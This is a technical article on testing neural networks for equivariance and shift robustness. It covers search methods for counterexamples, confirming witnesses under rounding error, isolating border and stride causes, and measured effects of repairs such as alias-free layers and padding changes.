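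Gradient search starts from a random input, computes the gradient of the defect with respect to the input values, and takes a step in the direction that increases the defect. If a value leaves the domain, the search moves it back to the nearest allowed value. It repeats this for many steps and from many starting points. The method can handle thousands of input values, but it gets stuck where the gradient is zero. In the earlier example x₁ + x₂ + 100 · ReLU(x₁ − 0.99), the defect is zero wherever both inputs are below 0.99, so a search that starts there never moves.

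Gradient search also works poorly when the tester fixes the image and looks for the worst transformation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image width. The classifier's loss had many local peaks, where gradient search got stuck. Trying all 775 combinations on a grid of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts was much more effective, reducing accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A grid can miss violations between its points, but *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that accuracy fell only slightly further with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations.

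The third method solves linear programs on settled cells, where every relevant ReLU has a fixed sign. These programs find any violation in such a cell, but they give no information about cells the search has not reached. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) tested a search of this kind on pairs of networks that should agree. Within two minutes per case, the search found a disagreement in 890 of 900 cases, while a mixed-integer solver did so in 315 cases. Each case was a small box around a point where random sampling had already found a disagreement, so the result does not show how well the method finds rare violations.

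### Why a failed search proves nothing

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to have violations that are hard to find. They chose an input near each of several training points and trained the network to misclassify it while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly. They then attacked the networks with gradient search, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. In 26 networks with at most 75 input values, both attacks missed 206 of the planted counterexamples.

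In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, although the search boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. A search can therefore come very close to a violation without finding it. These tests concerned the predicted class, but an equivariance defect can be confined to an equally small region.

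The planted inputs also exposed false proofs. On one network with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" all nine false claims when they split cells by ReLU sign. Both tools used a library that treated the pooling stride as equal to the window size, which was wrong for this network. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

A search that finds no counterexample proves equivariance only if it tries every case. For one image and eight shifts, eight comparisons show whether the network is equivariant to those shifts on that image, up to rounding error, but not on any other image.

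### A stopping rule that never fires

The branch-and-bound search of Duan and colleagues, as printed, can run forever without reaching a verdict. For each cell, it applies two rules to the lower bound LB and the upper bound UB on the margin g(x), the tolerance minus the largest defect coordinate:

- If LB ≥ 0, it adds the cell to the certificate.
- If UB < 0, it reports a counterexample.

If neither rule applies, it tries to split the cell.

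The rule for counterexamples applies only if every point of the cell violates the tolerance. For example, the function g(x) = x on the interval from −1 to 1 is affine, so there is nothing to split, and its exact bounds are LB = −1 and UB = 1. Neither rule applies, although every negative x is a counterexample. As printed, the algorithm leaves the cell in its queue. Its budget counts only splits and new guards, so it selects the same cell forever. Removing each cell from the queue before adding its parts would be worse, because the queue would become empty and the algorithm would report a false proof.

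This can also happen with real defects. In the swap example with a tolerance of 0.05, every cell contains the point (0, 0), where the defect is zero and the margin is positive. The upper bound is therefore never negative, so the printed rules cannot return the witness (0, 1).

Minimising g on every settled cell fixes this. If the minimum is negative, the point where it occurs is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell is safe. For g(x) = x, the minimum is −1, at x = −1. Duan and colleagues already use this rule in their discussion of robustness, noting that a negative minimum yields a counterexample.

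A negative lower bound on an unsettled cell does not prove that the cell contains a counterexample, because the bound may be loose. The search can still evaluate g at a few points in the cell and stop if any value is negative, which often saves many splits.

### Confirming a witness

A point returned by a solver is a confirmed counterexample only if running the network on it reproduces the violation. When tools disagreed in the 2025 verification competition, the organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, required the tool that claimed a violation to supply a valid counterexample. They ignored the outputs listed in the tools' files, some of which were missing or wrong, and ran each input again in onnxruntime, a widely used program for running networks. To check a counterexample to equivariance, the tester has to run the network on both x and Tx.

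The tester should use the same software, hardware and precision as the deployed network, because a deployed program can violate a property proved in exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use rounding differences, such as those between single and double precision, to detect where they are running and change their predictions accordingly. All the verifiers they tested could give wrong results on such networks. A counterexample found on one machine may also fail to be a counterexample on another.

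#### Rounding error

The tester then has to compare the defect with rounding error. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers differ by 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and by 2⁻²³ ≈ 10⁻⁷ in single precision. A network rounds many times, so for values near 1, defects around 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision or a few times 10⁻⁷ in single precision are probably rounding error. For values near 1,000, these figures are about a thousand times larger. Large intermediate values that cancel can also make rounding error larger, even when the output is small.

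Repeating the calculation in higher precision usually distinguishes a genuine violation from a rounding error. Moving from single to double precision shrinks rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million but barely changes a genuine violation. For a ReLU network, a tester can also calculate with exact fractions, because the stored weights and inputs are fractions and the network only adds, multiplies and compares them. This determines whether the defect on the tested input is exactly zero when nothing is rounded.

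Sometimes the defect is large enough to leave no doubt. In the trained network that gave a counterexample to the smaller erosion margin, the relative difference was about 0.1.

#### The claimed domain

A witness must also lie in the domain of the claim. Linear programming solvers tolerate tiny violations of their constraints, so they may return a pixel value of 1.0000001 when the limit is 1. Images from an ordinary camera contain only multiples of 1/255, and rounding a witness to these values can remove a small violation. If the claim covers only images with a blank margin, or only shifts by multiples of the total stride, the tester must check those conditions too.

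### The CIFAR-10 shift test

The failures in Duan and colleagues' image experiment are easy to misread. Their network has two 3×3 convolutional layers with stride 1 and one pixel of zero padding, each followed by a ReLU. Global average pooling and a linear layer then produce scores for ten classes. Most of the 58 failures in their one-pixel shift test came from diagonal shifts. If the reported 85% pass rate is the share of images that passed, the 15 other images failed on about four shifts each.

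Although the test compared only predicted classes, each failure shows that the defect is at least half the winning class's lead for that image, which rules out any smaller tolerance. The paper does not report these leads, so the limit cannot be calculated.

The choice of filler also matters. After normalisation, black was −1 and white was 1, but the program filled the empty pixels with 0, which is mid-grey. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biases the test and recommend −1 instead. However, the first layer also pads the image with 0, so black filler would create a dark line between the picture and the grey padding, whereas grey filler blends in. They state in a footnote that the conclusion holds for other fill values, but give no results for them in the appendix.

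Diagonal shifts may have failed more often because they replace more of the image. A diagonal shift by one pixel replaces 63 of the 1,024 pixels, while a horizontal or vertical shift replaces 32.

The failures are consistent with the paper's theorem on translation equivariance, though the theorem has other problems. Photographs fill the frame, so they lack the margin the theorem requires. The theorem also covers only the feature map, not a class predicted from the map's average.

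The failures must come from the border, through the pixels that leave, the filler that enters or the padding that stays in place. The network has stride 1, so every whole-pixel shift is admissible, and with circular padding and circular shifts it would be exactly invariant for any choice of weights.

### Isolating the cause

In most networks, several causes can act at once. A tester can separate them by changing one condition of the test at a time.

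| Change | If the defect disappears | If the defect remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only safe output positions | The border caused it | Suspect stride, a layer that depends on position, or a programming error |
| Use only admissible shifts | Misalignment with the output grid caused it | Suspect the border, a layer that depends on position, or a programming error |
| Use circular padding and circular shifts | The border caused it | Suspect stride, a layer that depends on position, or a programming error |

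If the defect shrinks but doesn't disappear, it probably has more than one cause, and the tester can combine the changes. Changing the filler is less decisive. If the defect changes with the filler, the entering pixels contribute to it, but if it stays the same, the padding or the stride may still be responsible.

Cropping has to come before any global pooling, since pooling mixes safe and unsafe positions. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing of 2D spatial data* (2025) used cropping on a network that sharpens satellite-style images tile by tile, and compared the joined tiles with an output calculated entirely from real pixels. Without cropping, a cross-shaped seam appeared between the tiles. Removing one pixel from each tile's edge made the seam much weaker. Even with a five-pixel crop, zero padding produced larger errors than padding that extrapolated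 the image, so the border's influence reached more than five pixels in.

The influence of padded zeros can spread quickly. *Don't Think It Twice* (2024) found that, in a network for sensor signals, they affected more than half of the values after the fifth layer.

#### Measuring each layer

The tester can also measure the defect after each layer. If it is at the level of rounding after layer 3 but not after layer 4, layer 4 introduced it. This works even inside a single layer. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives the example of max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 on the row

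0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

The pooling output is 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the input by one position changes it to 1, 1, 1, 1. Splitting the pooling into two steps shows the cause. The first step takes the maximum at every position of the row, treated as a ring, and gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which shifts correctly with the input. The second step keeps every second value, which selects 0, 1, 0, 1 before the shift and 1, 1, 1, 1 after it. The subsampling therefore breaks equivariance.

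Testing a network with random weights helps to separate the effects of its design from those of training. *REViT-v2* (2026) tested an untrained image transformer designed to respect rotations and reflections, taking measurements after the first layer and just before the classifier. The version with 45° rotations already showed errors after the first layer, which the paper attributes to interpolation.

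Large defects in later layers are harder to interpret because each layer can amplify or suppress errors from earlier ones. Gruver and colleagues account for this by multiplying each layer's own error by the sensitivity of all the layers after it. They found that much of the final error in convolutional networks came from downsampling and nonlinear layers.

Shen and colleagues traced the equivariance error of EScAIP, a model that predicts atomic forces, to its last linear layer. They proved that the spread of that layer's weights controls the error. During training, this spread had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of the loss due to imperfect equivariance.

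Layer-by-layer measurement requires knowing how the hidden features should transform. When this is unknown, Schlesinger and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between a layer's features for an input and its features for the transformed input. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one set of features from the other. The highest possible value implies that a reversible rule connects the two, as equivariance requires. But any layer that loses no information has such a rule, so a high value does not prove equivariance with the intended T′.

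#### Simplifying the witness

Witnesses from automatic searches often look like noise. A tester can simplify them by setting blocks of pixels to zero, one at a time, and keeping each change that leaves the defect above the tolerance. The violation depends on the pixels that remain. If none remain, a blank image is itself a witness, as in the impulse example, and the cause must be the biases together with the padding.

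### Repairs and their measured effects

Some violations of equivariance are better left uncorrected. Kayhan and van Gemert point out that photographers tend to put the subject in the centre and the sky at the top, so position in the image can be useful information for a network. If the task requires equivariance, the main options are to retrain the network, average its outputs or change its layers.

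#### Retraining on witnesses

Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower. When using the network, they took a majority vote over its predictions on several random transformations of the input. With both methods, accuracy on ImageNet under the worst transformation in the grid was 56%, compared with 34% for a network trained on ordinary random transformations.

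Retraining makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. It also changes the weights, so earlier certificates no longer apply. A tester should retest the old counterexamples and then search for new ones, because the retrained network may fail elsewhere.

#### Averaging over the group

*EquiVLA* (2026) applied a version of group averaging to a robot controller that takes camera images and written instructions. It averaged the image features over transformed copies and also made the part that chooses the robot's actions equivariant. Across 500 observations and eight rotations, the mean equivariance error fell from 7.754 to 0.284. The paper attributes the remaining error to the way the image network divides the picture into a grid.

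Making a network much more equivariant can improve its accuracy only slightly. In the atomic-force model of Shen and colleagues, imperfect equivariance accounts for a fraction of a percent of the loss, so averaging over all rotations would reduce the loss by only that amount.

Averaging over shifts can also require a lot of computation. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches, so moving the image changes which pixels share a patch. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) runs a network with the patch grid in several positions, realigns the outputs and averages them. With patches 16 pixels wide, the grid has 256 possible positions, so a complete average takes 256 runs.

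#### Changing stride and sampling

Changes to the layers can remove a cause completely. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) compares two remedies, adaptive polyphase sampling and the paper's own alias-free design, in XCiT-Nano, a small image transformer. The alias-free design filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution and after each nonlinear step. All tests used ImageNet and circular shifts. The last two columns give accuracy when an attacker can choose the worst shift in a grid.

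| Version | Accuracy without shifts | Same class, random whole-pixel shift | Same class, random half-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst whole-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Random trials underestimate how much harm shifts can do. In the original network, a random whole-pixel shift changed the predicted class of 16% of images, but the worst shift in the grid made 28% of the correct predictions wrong. Adaptive sampling loses no accuracy under whole-pixel shifts, as its proof guarantees, but half-pixel shifts still cause errors. The alias-free version handles both almost equally well but needs more computation.

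Blurring before subsampling is a simpler remedy, but it works less well on images unlike the training data. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that, on such images, a one-pixel shift could still change the top prediction of networks that use blurring up to 20% of the time.

#### Changing the border

According to Kayhan and van Gemert, circular padding requires no more computation than zero padding, while full convolution made ResNet-50 15% slower to train on ImageNet.

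Neither kind of padding restores the part of a scene that leaves the frame. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) took networks built to withstand circular shifts and tested them on realistic ones, where new content enters at the edge. A one-pixel shift could still fool these networks 11% of the time. Shifman and Weiss also propose a different way of cropping the image before it enters the network. With this change, a one-pixel shift could fool leading image models less than 5% of the time, but their accuracy fell by about one percentage point.
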